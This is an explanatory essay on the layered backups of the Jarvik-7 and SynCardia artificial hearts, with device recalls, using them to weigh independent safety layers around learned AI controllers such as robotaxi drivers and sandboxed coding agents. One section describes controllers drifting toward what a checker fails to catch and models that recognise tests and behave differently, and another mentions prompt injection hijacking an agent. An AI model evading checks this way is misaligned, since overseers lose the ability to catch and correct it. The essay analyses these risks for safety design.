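# The Jarvik-7's backup systems and the case for independent safety layers around learned AI controllers

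## The Jarvik-7, learned controllers and the question that links them

The Jarvik-7 was a total artificial heart. It replaced both ventricles, the heart's two lower pumping chambers, so the patient had no natural pump to fall back on. A team at the University of Utah developed it, and in December 1982 a dentist named Barney Clark became the first person to receive one as a permanent replacement. A drive console outside the body powered the device by sending pulses of compressed air through two tubes in the patient's skin. The patient would die if the pulses stopped, so consoles of this kind carried reserves of air and electricity.

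Engineers now face a related problem with artificial intelligence, as more and more machines and programs run under controllers that are trained instead of programmed by hand and that sometimes do the wrong thing. One possible protection is a separate mechanism outside the controller, with its own power supply, that keeps working when the controller goes wrong. The Jarvik-7 is an early case of backup equipment around a controller on which a life depended, but it is much less clear how much of that case applies to AI.

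### The heart and its descendants

Each artificial ventricle was a plastic shell divided by a flexible diaphragm, with blood on one side and air on the other. Cooper Hewitt's *Jarvik-7 Total Artificial Heart (USA)*, a museum record of a heart that a patient wore in 1985, describes a diaphragm of four polyurethane layers and valves with tilting discs of titanium and carbon. The heart had four valves, an inlet and an outlet for each ventricle.

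The console controller, which sits inside the drive console, times and shapes the air pulses and does not learn. It sends each pulse down a driveline, one of the two air tubes. The air pushes the diaphragm outward, and the diaphragm pushes blood through the outflow valve, to the lungs from the right ventricle and to the rest of the body from the left. When the pressure falls, the ventricle refills from the atria, the upper chambers that the surgeon leaves in place. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2004), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote when it approved the Jarvik-7's direct descendant, gives a maximum of 70 millilitres per stroke and 9.5 litres per minute.

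Willem Kolff, a pioneer of artificial organs, led the Utah team and hired Robert Jarvik in 1971. Kolff usually named each heart after the investigator working on it. According to *Evolution of Artificial Hearts*, this left Jarvik with the credit and Kolff forgotten. Jarvik also headed Symbion, the company that manufactured the device.

The surgeon William DeVries implanted the heart in Clark, who lived for another 112 days. *Clinical use of the total artificial heart* (1984), the clinical report on the case, records that a faulty valve forced the surgeons to replace the left ventricle on day 13, and that the heart otherwise worked well until the end. Clark's kidneys and blood pressure failed while the pump was still moving a normal volume of blood. DeVries told reporters in March 1983 that the lungs failed first, then the brain, and "when the key was turned off, his heart failed." The documentary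 maker Retro Report later used footage of these remarks.

William Schroeder received the second permanent Jarvik-7 in November 1984 and lived for 620 days, though he had the first of four strokes within three weeks. *The Total Artificial Heart* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) reports that three more people received one as a permanent heart. After that, surgeons used the Jarvik-7 mainly to keep patients alive until a donor heart arrived. Symbion stopped production in 1990, when it no longer met FDA requirements on record-keeping and reporting. A new company, CardioWest, took over the design in 1991 and later became SynCardia. Surgeons have implanted the SynCardia heart in more than 2,100 patients. SynCardia's *The Emperor Program* lists two current drivers, one for the hospital and a battery-powered one that patients can carry home.

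This line of descent matters because the fullest public descriptions of the console date from the CardioWest years. Jarvik founded Jarvik Heart after he lost control of Symbion. In *Robert Jarvik, MD on the Jarvik-7*, an interview on the company's website, he insists that CardioWest kept the pump design and external power system of the smaller Jarvik-7, apart from narrower air tubes and a newer computer. He had a reputation to defend, but he no longer had any part in making the device, so the CardioWest documents are probably a fair guide to the original, at least for the basic arrangement.

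### Stopping safely and carrying on

Nobody could switch off the Jarvik-7 safely, as DeVries's remark about the key suggests, and this is the most important fact about it as a machine. A *safe state* is a condition a system can stay in without causing harm, such as a car being parked. A *fail-safe* system goes to its safe state when something breaks, like train brakes that clamp on when they lose air pressure. A *fail-operational* system keeps working when something breaks, because stopping would itself cause harm. An artificial heart has to be fail-operational because a patient without ventricles has no safe state.

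Engineers usually make a system fail-operational through *redundancy*, which means having more than one part that can do the same job. A *failover* is the switch, automatic or manual, from a failed part to its backup. In the CardioWest console, two air tanks, a backup power supply and a battery took over automatically when the outside air or current stopped.

Redundancy has a well-known weakness, the *common-cause failure*, in which one event or shared flaw disables several redundant parts together. For example, a second battery helps little if the fault is in the wire that both batteries feed. Engineers therefore care at least as much about how separate the parts are as about how many there are. A controller and its safeguard are *independently powered* if no single power fault can disable both.

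### Controllers that come from training

A *learned controller* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules written by engineers. Driving systems are the clearest physical example. In the purest version, which Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) attributes to Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, or weights, training adjusts gradually. Such a network stops at a red light because training adjusted its weights to make it stop, without any engineer writing code for that behaviour.

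The robotaxi company Waymo describes this training in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The driving model practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. A second model, the critic, searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to those moments and trains the driving model on them.

A *safety layer* is a separate mechanism that can limit, overrule or replace a controller's actions. In a Waymo car, the learned driver proposes a path, and a validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop". Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a somewhat different design from the chip maker Nvidia, in which an end-to-end learned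 driver runs in parallel with a "classical" safety system. Both companies are describing their own products, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo.

A safety layer can be partly outside the controller. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the layer is itself an AI system. According to the company's 2025 account, one underlying model also produces both the proposed paths and signals for checking them. If that model fails to detect a cyclist, the driver and the checker could conceivably both miss the cyclist, which would be a common-cause failure. It is unclear how much the checker relies on those signals. Neither Waymo post mentions the layer's power supply.

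The software example is an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, issuing commands to read files, run programs or contact other computers. Anthropic makes an agent called Claude Code and offers a "sandbox" that uses operating system features to confine it to certain directories and approved servers. These limits apply whatever the model produces, even if an attacker has hijacked it with instructions hidden in a document (a "prompt injection"). According to Anthropic's documentation, the standard sandbox covers the commands Claude runs but not everything else in a session, such as some built-in tools and add-on programs. To put the whole session behind one boundary, a user has to run the entire program inside a container or a similar wrapper.

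### Three kinds of failure

Whether a second layer helps depends a good deal on why the first one failed.

Backups handle failures from *random wear* best, because two copies of an aging part rarely give out at the same moment. Engineers can also estimate how often such failures occur. The maker of the CardioWest heart ran eleven units on the bench for a combined 6,715 days without a failure. That doesn't prove the failure rate is zero, so the FDA summary gives a cautious estimate of at least 2,916 days between failures on average, with 90% confidence. This is 6,715 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. The chance of running for *t* days without a failure is then at least e^(−*t*/2916), or 0.88 for a full year. This calculation assumes that an old unit is no more likely to fail on a given day than a new one, which is optimistic for a diaphragm that flexes with every beat.

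*Design error* is present in every copy from the start. After five drivelines leaked during the CardioWest trial, the maker moved the wire reinforcement inside the tube, and the FDA summary records no later leaks. A spare driveline of the old design would have had the same weakness. The problem is worse for learned controllers because copying a network copies its mistakes exactly. A second computer in the car running the same weights on the same sensor data will generally make the same error at the same time.

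*Strategic failure* is misbehaviour that depends on the safeguard, and it can arise in two ways. The first requires no scheming. If training rewards a driving model for finishing trips and penalises it whenever the checker steps in, the model will tend to drift toward whatever the checker fails to catch, good or bad. In the second, the controller reasons about the safeguard. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announces an international expert review, which found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. That finding concerns safety tests and does not show that any model has worked around a layer like Waymo's, but a model that can recognise when it is being checked has much of what it would need to do so.

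The heart has no counterpart to this third kind. Its air tanks work equally well whatever the console controller is doing, because the controller cannot learn about them. Adding copies of a checker doesn't solve the problem, because every copy has the same gaps and misses the same actions.

### Keeping a machine running and holding one back

A more basic difficulty is that the Jarvik-7's backups existed to keep a machine running, while most AI safeguards exist to limit what one does. A reserve air tank does the same job as the supply it replaces, but a sandbox or path checker does a different job from the controller, often by blocking the controller's actions.

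This changes what happens when the safeguard loses power. A flat backup battery harms nobody as long as the wall current holds, but a restraining layer without power leaves the controller unrestrained, unless engineers have built the system so that the controller can act only while the layer is running and approving its actions. In that case, a power cut to the layer stops the controller, and a separate power supply keeps the system available but adds little safety. Stopping will often be good enough for a software agent, since an agent that stops halfway through a task usually does limited damage.

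Cutting off every command to a car at motorway speed does not put it in a safe state, because something still has to steer it to the side of the road. For the minute or so that takes, the safety layer needs power, working sensors and some ability to drive. This case most resembles the artificial heart, and the argument for independent power looks strongest here.

The two jobs also differ in how much judgment they require. Loss of air pressure is easy to detect, and switching to the reserve tank unnecessarily only wastes some air. A restraining layer has to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. It can miss a dangerous action (a *failure on demand*) or intervene when nothing is wrong (a *spurious trip*), and making it stricter usually reduces failures on demand but increases spurious trips. A spurious trip can also be dangerous, for example if the car brakes hard in front of a truck.

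### An argument by analogy

Applying the Jarvik-7's lessons to AI is an argument by analogy. It assumes that because the two systems are alike in some respects, what worked for one should work for the other. The argument is only as good as the similarity between them in the respects that made the solution work. No one appears to have published this comparison. The closest discussion is about high-reliability engineering in general, the discipline behind spacecraft and bridges, and whether its methods suit advanced AI.

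Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, and that dismissing them is a serious mistake. Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, disagrees, at least in part. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, though he says he is no expert in reliability. He says high-reliability engineering begins with knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters. For example, a sensor must deliver a certain measurement at a certain interval with no more than a certain error. An artificial heart's behavior can be specified almost this completely, but the behavior of an AI that could found and run a company on its own can't be, because the AI's value would lie in doing things nobody had thought to specify.

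Byrnes argues that a list of what the AI must not do is not enough for a safety layer, because a capable enough system, held to the letter of the list, will find the loopholes. When one reader objected that engineers could still make AI very reliable at narrow tasks, he replied that this was like testing a car on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast through cold rain. He still regards the old methods as the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time in conditions nobody could test, but admits he does not know how to apply them to AI of this kind.

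His argument is about AI far more advanced than a robotaxi or a coding assistant, and it is weaker when applied to those systems. A checker can test a robotaxi's proposed path against the laws of physics before the car follows it, and a coding assistant's list of permitted directories is short and exact. But such limits don't prevent all harm, because a path that breaks no rule can still end in a collision, and an agent can ruin a file it had permission to edit.

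## Design documents: how the drive kept the heart pumping

The drive system had no safe state for the patient, so it had to keep sending air to the heart when a part broke. Two machines show how engineers tried to do this: the Utah heart driver, which kept Barney Clark alive in 1982 and 1983, and the CardioWest console, which the FDA approved in 2004. The CardioWest console switched to reserve air and electricity automatically. It also had a spare controller, but the maker's directions indicate that a person had to switch to it.

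### The Utah heart driver

The Utah driver weighed about 375 pounds (170 kilograms) and was roughly the size of a wheelchair. Smith, Hastings and colleagues, including Clark's surgeon, William DeVries, described it first-hand in *Management of the Artificial Heart Driver* (1984). They wanted perfusionists, who run heart-lung machines during surgery, to learn to operate the driver, so they wrote more about the operator's job than about the machine's internal design.

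The driver ran on compressed air, electricity and, optionally, vacuum. The compressed air pumped the heart and could come from a hospital outlet or portable cylinders of air or nitrogen. The vacuum drew air out of the ventricles between beats to help them fill with blood, but it seemed to make very little difference in Clark.

If the mains failed, rechargeable batteries took over immediately. Portable cylinders provided the reserve air, and a supply the size of two scuba tanks lasted about four to six hours. Smith and colleagues don't say how long the batteries lasted. They also don't mention an automatic switch from hospital air to the cylinders, so an attendant may have had to switch by hand.

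The driver had alarms, though the paper does not list them. The operator was expected to understand the alarms and the emergency power supplies, recognise whether those supplies were working, and know when to renew or replace them. The operator's checks were part of the backup system, because a battery that has lost its charge looks much like a good one until the mains fail.

The cardiac output monitor and diagnostic unit (COMDU) measured the heart's performance from outside the body. Blood entering a ventricle pushes an equal volume of air back out through the driveline, so the unit could calculate the volume of blood from the volume of air. It displayed every third beat on a screen, with the filling rate, stroke volume and output per minute for each ventricle. Smith and colleagues considered it critical for diagnosing problems with both the heart and the driver. They give no indication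 that the COMDU could change the driver's settings itself, and a person had to act on the information it provided.

The operator managed only a few settings: the heart rate (40 to 200 beats per minute), the share of each beat that the driver spent pushing air in, the strength of the vacuum, and a separate air pressure for each ventricle. One driver ran both ventricles at the same rate, so running them at different rates required two drivers.

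### Why the ventricles needed so little control

The drive needed only a few settings because the ventricles adjust their own output. Smith and colleagues call them "non-sucking pumps", meaning each pumps out only the blood that flows into it. Similarly, a natural heart ejects more blood when more blood fills it, a relationship known as Starling's law.

The artificial heart pumps more blood when more returns because of how its diaphragm moves. After each pulse of air, returning blood pushes the diaphragm back until the next pulse arrives. When the patient gets up and walks, more blood returns, pushes the diaphragm back further, and leaves with the next pulse. The controller does not detect the change or respond to it.

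The operator has to leave room for this extra blood, and Slepian, Smith and Copeland explain how in *The SynCardia CardioWest Total Artificial Heart*. A CardioWest ventricle holds 70 millilitres, but the operator sets the rate and the length of each pulse so that only 50 to 60 millilitres of blood enter, leaving a cushion of 10 to 20 millilitres of air. At 120 beats per minute, pumping 55 millilitres per beat gives an output of 6.6 litres per minute. If returning blood fills the whole ventricle, output rises by 27%, to 8.4 litres per minute, with no change to the settings.

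The pulse also has to be strong enough to empty the ventricle every time. Slepian and colleagues set the air pressure on the right side 30 millimetres of mercury (mmHg, the usual unit of blood pressure) above the pressure in the artery to the lungs, and on the left side 60 mmHg above the pressure in the body's arteries. With these margins, a moderate rise in the patient's blood pressure should not leave blood behind in the ventricle.

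The same mechanism helps balance the two sides. Suppose the right ventricle briefly sends more blood into the lungs than the left ventricle takes out. Blood collects in the lungs, the pressure there rises, and the left ventricle fills more on the following beats. An electronic controller would need sensors and a rule to correct the imbalance.

This self-regulation has limits. Once a ventricle fills completely, its output can rise only if the operator raises the rate. The ventricles of Clark's heart held 100 millilitres and could pump as much as 13 litres per minute, or 130 full beats a minute. Output also falls if the patient bleeds heavily or something blocks blood from entering the ventricles, however well the driver is working.

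Self-regulation also made the controller much easier to back up. A replacement needed only the same few settings, which Slepian and colleagues say rarely needed changing. It could work without knowing what the patient was doing or what had happened a minute earlier. A backup system for a self-driving car has a much harder job, because it has to know where the road and the other vehicles are when it takes over.

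### The CardioWest console

The CardioWest console has much fuller documentation. SynCardia's *CardioWest Total Artificial Heart (TAH) Directions for Use* describes the console's parts and gives rules for operating it. A revision, SynCardia's *temporary Total Artificial Heart (TAH-t) Instructions for Use* (2005), keeps the same rules. Both refer readers to a separate operator's manual for detailed procedures.

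Each console carried two tanks of reserve air and switched to them automatically. SynCardia told hospitals to keep eight tanks in all so staff could replace empty ones. According to the FDA, the company tested how long the batteries lasted and checked the backup air and power under simulated use. Neither the FDA's summary nor the directions give a running time. The Utah team reported four to six hours for its cylinders, but that figure may not apply to this machine.

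Each console contained a primary and a backup controller. Staff had to set the backup to the same values as the primary so the patient would get the same pulses after a transfer. SynCardia also required a second complete console, which gave the hospital four controllers for one patient.

Two separate devices in the console raised alarms. A monitoring computer showed the heart's output beat by beat and warned staff if it fell below 3.5 litres per minute. Its program, WCOMDU, was probably descended from the Utah unit, judging by the name. An alarm panel covered dangerous changes in drive pressure and the state of the backup air and batteries. It also raised an alarm if the computer stopped monitoring the patient.

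This panel was the closest thing in the console to a safeguard outside the controller. It had its own key switch, and SynCardia forbade staff to turn it off, muffle it or tamper with its mute button. But it could only alert people, so it was not a full safety layer. It is also unclear whether the panel had its own battery, which matters for any comparison with independently powered safeguards.

It is unclear how much of this equipment Clark's driver had. Smith and colleagues mention no second controller, standby driver or automatic switch to reserve air. The labels "Primary" and "Reserve" in their picture of the control panel may not refer to a pair of controllers, because SynCardia later used those words for its air tanks and called its second controller the "backup". The CardioWest heart's link to the Jarvik-7 does not settle the question either. According to Slepian and colleagues, it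 was a modified version of the smaller Jarvik-7, which surgeons first implanted in 1986, more than three years after Clark's operation.

The table below therefore keeps the two machines apart. "No figure" means that the documents give no running time.

| Fault | What detects it | What takes over | Who or what switches | How long the backup lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah: mains failure | Unclear | Rechargeable batteries | The driver, immediately | No figure |
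| Utah: loss of hospital air | Unclear | Portable cylinders | Unclear, possibly an attendant | About 4 to 6 hours |
| CardioWest: mains failure | The console | Backup power supply and battery | The console | No figure |
| CardioWest: loss of outside air | The console | Two air tanks | The console | No figure, but staff can fit fresh tanks |
| CardioWest: primary controller failure | The alarm panel, if drive pressure becomes critical | Backup controller | Almost certainly a person with a key | No fixed limit, but staff should change consoles quickly |
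| CardioWest: failure of the whole console | Staff, or the alarm panel if it still works | Second console | A person, who moves the drivelines | As long as the second console keeps working |
| CardioWest: monitoring computer failure | The alarm panel | Nothing, though the controller should keep pumping | Nobody | No backup for the readings |
| CardioWest: kinked driveline | Low-output alarm | Nothing | A person has to straighten the tube | No backup |
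| CardioWest: torn diaphragm | A drop in the maximum stroke volume to below 50 millilitres | Possibly the remaining layers | Nobody | No figure |
| CardioWest: stuck valve | Low-output alarm | Nothing | Doctors have to free or replace it | No backup |

### When the mains failed

If the wall current failed while a CardioWest patient was in bed, the backup power supply and battery took over automatically, and the controller kept sending pulses at the same rate and pressure. The air tanks stayed in reserve as long as the hospital's air was still flowing. A power cut across the whole building might also stop the hospital's air compressors. The console would then draw on both its tanks and its battery, and could keep the heart pumping only until one of them ran out.

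The alarm panel showed staff the state of both reserves. They had to find a working socket, restore the air or fit fresh tanks before the reserves ran down. They had plenty of practice, because the console switched to the same reserves whenever they unplugged it to move the patient around the hospital. This routine use probably exposed weak batteries and faulty tanks that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until an emergency.

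The automatic switch still depended on human preparation. When setting up the console, an operator had to open the valves on both tanks, confirm that the tanks were full, and check the lamps that showed the batteries charging. If the operator forgot to open the valves, the console would presumably have switched to tanks that could not supply air.

### When the controller failed

A failed controller was more dangerous because the pulses could stop. Losing drive pressure would set off the alarm panel, but the panel could not start the other controller.

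SynCardia's directions leave the transfer procedure to the separate operator's manual, but they strongly suggest that a person made the switch. They describe the change to reserve air and power as automatic, but not the change of controller. They mention a "controller switch key", which staff had to keep attached to the console. They also refer readers to the operator's manual for "transfer to backup controller" alongside moving the patient and replacing the console, which are both jobs for staff.

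The rules about the key fit this reading. Staff had to take it out of the primary controller's switch before moving the patient and could keep it on a Velcro patch near the backup air tanks. This probably stopped anyone from turning off the working controller by accident, while leaving the key within reach in an emergency.

Most likely, then, the alarm sounded and someone reached the console, took the key and turned on the backup controller. Until the backup started, the heart pumped little or no blood. SynCardia warned that chest compressions and defibrillation would not work on these patients, so staff had no other way to keep blood moving while they looked for the key. After the transfer, the console had only one working controller, and staff were to run it that way only for as long as it took to change to the second console.

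SynCardia does not explain why the console switched its supplies automatically but not its controllers. One plausible reason is that a lost supply is easier to recognise than a failing controller. A controller can stop, run at the wrong rate or push too weakly, and a kinked driveline can cause some of the same symptoms. An automatic switch would have to tell these problems apart, and a faulty switch could disconnect a healthy controller. A trained person nearby could check the tubing before switching controllers.

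The two controllers shared a console, a main power switch and an outside air supply. SynCardia warned against using air of poor or unknown quality, and dirty or damp air could presumably harm both controllers. But each controller had its own lamp for mains power and battery charging, which suggests that each had its own battery. The directions do not describe the wiring, so it is hard to tell whether a single electrical fault could have stopped both. The second console protected better against these shared faults, as long as staff did not connect it to the same bad air.

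### A pump worked by foot

All these backups relied on stored energy that could run out. In *Manual back-up drive for artificial heart*, David Skillin (1989), an inventor in San Diego, proposed a pump that ran on human effort instead. He worried that a power cut could outlast the batteries, and he designed the pump specifically for the Jarvik-7.

To use the foot pump, an attendant would disconnect the drivelines from the console at their quick-release couplings, attach them to two tubes from the pump, and step repeatedly on a rubber bellows. Each step pushed air through a Y-shaped connector into both ventricles. When the attendant lifted their foot, the bellows sprang back and drew the air out, which let the ventricles refill with blood.

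An ordinary foot pump has a valve that stops air from flowing back. Skillin left this valve out because trapped air would have held the diaphragms in place after the first step. He added a small intake valve that let in air to replace any that leaked. He also put an adjustable valve in the tube to the right ventricle, which needs much less pressure than the left because it pumps only to the lungs. In the CardioWest system, for example, the air pressure was typically 50 to 70 mmHg on the right and 180 to 200 mmHg on the left. The attendant read the pressure on a gauge like the one on a blood pressure cuff.

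The self-regulating ventricles would have made the attendant's task easier. The attendant did not need to deliver an exact volume of air with each step, as long as the pressure emptied the ventricles and the pause gave them time to refill.

This backup was more independent of the console than any other in these documents. It used none of the console's electricity, air or controllers, and shared only the patient's drivelines and heart with it. But someone nearby had to be able to connect it almost at once and then keep stepping. Skillin claimed that stepping took little strength and that one person could continue for a long time without tiring. The patent includes no test of that claim on a patient, an animal or a bench model.

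There appears to be no published record of anyone using Skillin's pump on a patient. Google Patents lists the patent, *Manual back-up drive for artificial heart*, as expired for a fee-related reason, which usually means the owner stopped paying to keep it in force, though Google cautions that the status is an assumption.

The general idea did reach the market. AccessGUDID's *SynCardia Hand Pump* (2015), an entry in the US government's database of medical devices, lists a hand pump for sale under the same FDA approval number as the artificial heart. SynCardia's *Companion 2 Driver System Operator Manual* lists an "Optional Hand Pump" among the equipment for the hospital driver that replaced the CardioWest console. Neither document connects the pump to Skillin's patent or reports its use on a patient.

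### Parts with no duplicate

The drivelines, the valves and the ventricles had no working duplicate, and the diaphragms had only a partial one. The two ventricles could not back each other up. Blood has to pass through the right ventricle, the lungs and the left ventricle in turn, so the whole circulation fails if either side stops. The two drivelines could not back each other up either, because each supplied only one ventricle.

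A patient could block a driveline by lying on it. SynCardia told staff to check the tubes for kinks whenever the low-output alarm sounded. A backup controller could not fix this, because it would send air into the same blocked tube. Drivelines caused most of the malfunctions the FDA counted in the CardioWest trial.

Each diaphragm consisted of four thin layers. Smith and colleagues say the layers made the diaphragm flexible. Slepian and colleagues describe one layer facing the blood, one facing the air and two between them, with thin coatings of graphite separating the layers. Their diagram uses the label "Redundant Air Diaphragms", so the designers apparently also expected the remaining layers to keep air and blood apart if one tore.

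That protection was only partial, because the layers were all polyurethane and bent together on every beat, about 173,000 times a day at 120 beats per minute. Whatever wore out one layer was likely to be wearing out the others. SynCardia told staff that a maximum stroke volume below 50 millilitres could mean a diaphragm had failed, so they might get some warning. But they could not repair a diaphragm from outside the body, and a torn one caused one death in the trial.

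Each ventricle needed both its inlet valve and its outlet valve, and blood had no other route if one jammed. After the first permanent implants, according to Slepian and colleagues, the designers replaced the original Björk-Shiley valves with Medtronic-Hall valves and slowed the rise in the driver's air pressure at the start of each pulse to about 4,500 mmHg per second. A slower rise should put less stress on the valves, though Slepian and colleagues do not say whether that was why the designers made the change.

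Limited space in the chest helps explain why the designers put most of the duplicate parts outside the body. The CardioWest heart was already too large for many smaller patients, and SynCardia restricted it to people with a body surface area of at least 1.7 square metres. Hospitals had to keep a second complete implant kit, including spare ventricles, and a separate set of spare connectors and drivelines. Surgeons could use these during the original operation, but replacing a ventricle later meant opening the chest again.

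## Clinical records and recalls: what failed in patients

Barney Clark's surgeons had to replace his artificial left ventricle on day 13 because its mitral (inlet) valve was faulty. Histories of the case usually describe the valve as fractured, but the abstract of *Clinical use of the total artificial heart* reports only "dysfunction".

Over Clark's 112 days on the device, the right side pumped an average of 6.7 litres per minute and the left side 7.5. At the autopsy, doctors found the artificial heart intact and free of clots and infection. Clark had inhaled vomit about three weeks before he died, which led to pneumonia and sepsis. The backups could only protect patients from failures of the drive, which were a small share of what went wrong. They could not treat an infection or failing kidneys, and they could not have prevented William Schroeder's strokes.

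### Nineteen malfunctions in 7,079 days

The CardioWest trial gives the best count of adverse events. The FDA recorded 478 while 95 patients spent a combined 7,079 days on the device. Infections (142) and bleeding (71) were the most common. Only 19 events, or 4%, were equipment malfunctions, affecting 16 patients.

Drivelines kinked eleven times and leaked five times. One controller, one air tank and one diaphragm also failed. Of these 19 malfunctions, 17 involved parts without a full duplicate. A spare changes how a failure affects the patient, but it does not make the original part less likely to break, and a console with two controllers has twice as many controllers that can fail. Deaths are therefore more informative than malfunctions about whether duplication works.

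The diaphragm tear is the only failure the FDA names as a primary cause of a death. On day 115, a clot reduced the patient's blood flow, and surgeons had to remove a large collection of blood and air from around the lungs. The family refused another implant, and the patient died of multi-organ failure on day 124. Investigators could not reproduce the tear and never found its cause. The FDA knew of no other tears, in production or in patients, when it approved the heart in 2004.

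The family's refusal matters for interpreting this death because a replacement for the torn part existed, but using it required major surgery on someone already very ill. A spare that takes an operation to connect is of little practical use as a backup.

By contrast, the FDA does not list any of the 16 driveline faults as a primary cause of death, even though neither tube had a spare connected. Someone could straighten a kinked tube. Easy access to the part probably protected these patients more than a second set of tubes would have.

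The FDA counted another 11 events separately from the malfunctions. In three patients, a central catheter, a thin tube threaded into a large vein, obstructed one of the artificial valves. The valve was not defective, but the obstruction could affect blood flow much as a jammed valve would. The company added a warning to keep catheters away from the inflow valves. Extra air, power or controllers would not have helped, because the obstruction was in the path of the blood.

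These numbers are too small for a precise estimate of each part's reliability. For the controller, which failed once in 7,079 days, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one failure in about 1,270 days to one in about 280,000 days, assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

The trial provides even less evidence about the backups themselves. The FDA's table lists the controller and air tank failures but not how staff dealt with them. Even if the backup took over successfully both times, that would not rule out a fairly poor backup, because one that failed on three out of four occasions would still get through two emergencies about 6% of the time.

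The console was also approved only for use in hospital. Patients at home had to manage with much less help.

### Portable drivers that stopped without warning

SynCardia developed the Freedom driver so that patients could wait for a donor heart at home. It weighed six kilograms, compared with 180 for the large hospital console, and patients could carry it in a backpack. Its motor moved a piston that pushed compressed air through the drivelines. According to Scientific American's *A Change of Heart*, the driver had a backup motor and two batteries. Patients also had a second complete driver.

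In August 2015, SynCardia recalled some of these drivers after one stopped pumping. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Issues Class I Recall of Syncardia Freedom Driver* warned that the alarm would sound only after the driver had failed, and that the patient would lose consciousness immediately.

SynCardia (2015) reported that the patient whose case prompted the recall fainted when his driver stopped and its alarm sounded. His caregiver connected him to the backup driver, and he quickly regained consciousness with no permanent injury. The backup helped only because someone else was there to connect it, since he could not respond to the alarm while unconscious.

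The driver's internal backup motor evidently did not keep the patient conscious. SynCardia blamed a supplier's unauthorised rework of a component but did not name the component. Both motors may have needed it, or the switch to the second motor may have failed.

The recall also raises the possibility of a common-cause failure in a patient's primary and backup drivers. In the United States, 11 hospitals caring for 12 patients had 29 potentially affected drivers, more than two per patient, so some patients probably had both a primary and a backup from the suspect batches. SynCardia also gave the patient who fainted replacement "drivers", in the plural.

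A different fault led to another recall in October 2016. If the main circuit board failed, the driver could stop pumping without setting off any visible or audible alarm. The FDA's record of the recall lists five drivers at two hospitals. It appears in *Recall of SynCardia Freedom Driver System*, in the public database of device recalls kept by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). SynCardia told patients and caregivers that the only sign of this failure would be the loss of the driver's distinctive pumping sound.

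The pump and its alarm both depended on the same board. A buzzer with its own battery and pressure sensor could have alerted someone, though it would not have kept the pump running. The 2016 fault is therefore good evidence for giving a monitor its own electronics and power, separate from those of the machine it monitors. The fault reveals a design flaw but does not show how often such flaws cause harm. The recall record does not include how many boards failed or whether any patient was injured.

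The same month, the FDA updated doctors on the Companion 2, the 23-kilogram successor to the large hospital console. Patients who had needed emergency circulatory support before the implant had a higher death rate on the Companion 2 than on the older console. Death rates were similar for everyone else. The FDA also reported a difference in neurological events, a category that includes strokes. The headline of the news report, *Higher Mortality Identified in Patient Subset Using SynCardia Freedom Driver System* (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2016), mistakenly names the Freedom, which was not part of the comparison.

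The FDA's comparison used registry data on patients who received their hearts from June 2012 onwards. It was not randomized, so the patients on the Companion 2 may have been sicker to begin with. The result therefore does not show that the newer driver's backups were worse, or even that driver failures caused the extra deaths. But bench tests of a new driver would not have revealed this difference, which is why a regulator would keep checking after approval.

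### When a person has to make the switch

More people have used left ventricular assist devices than artificial hearts, so these devices provide more evidence about what happens when someone has to switch to a backup. An assist device helps the left ventricle pump and leaves the natural heart in place, so some patients still have a little circulation if the device stops, unlike people with a total artificial heart.

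The HeartMate II is one such pump. A cable through the skin connects it to a small controller that the patient wears, and each patient has a spare. To switch controllers, the patient or a caregiver has to unplug the cable from one and plug it into the other, and the pump has no power in between.

Thoratec, which made the HeartMate II, warned doctors about controller exchanges in 2014. Of the 2,142 patients prescribed its new model, the Pocket Controller, four had died while trying to change from one controller to another. Five more had fainted or shown other signs of poor blood flow, according to the New England Journal of Medicine. Eight of the nine had originally trained on an older controller. Two of those who died had attempted the exchange alone, against the instructions.

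By 2017, the toll had risen to 70 incidents in which the equipment malfunctioned after a controller exchange outside hospital, including 26 deaths and 19 injuries, according to the Star Tribune. Abbott, which then owned the product, issued an alert covering 28,882 controllers. The FDA warned that elderly or untrained patients could find the exchange very difficult, and that a slow or incorrect one could kill them.

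These numbers are hard to turn into a risk per exchange. Patients who changed controllers without trouble had no reason to report it, so nobody knows how many exchanges went well. The total could also include the nine cases from 2014. But 26 deaths show that the backup procedure was itself a serious hazard, even though every patient had a spare controller.

Abbott's spokesman said that some patients had made "unnecessary" controller exchanges. If so, they risked their lives by stopping a working pump to fix a problem that did not require it. Engineers would call this a spurious trip, though here a person triggered it.

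The manufacturer and the regulator emphasised different causes. Thoratec's early account pointed to training on the older model and to patients who ignored the instructions. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall HeartMate II System Controller* (2014) gives the cause as "Device Design", as does its *Class 1 Device Recall HeartMate II Left Ventricular Assist System* (2017) for the later recall. Abbott conceded that earlier training had not solved the problem. Its new measures included alignment marks on the controller, which suggests that people had struggled to line up the connector.

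The FDA's view is more convincing. The designers could have anticipated that a patient who needs the backup may be frightened, faint or alone, so a procedure that works only for a calm and well-practised person is a weak backup for an emergency at home.

### Pumps that ran but would not restart

Even a correctly performed exchange can fail if the pump does not restart. This happened with the HVAD, another left ventricular assist device, which Medtronic stopped selling in June 2021. Medtronic said it did so because HVAD patients had more strokes and other neurological problems, and higher mortality, than patients with competing pumps, and because some HVADs were slow to restart or did not restart at all.

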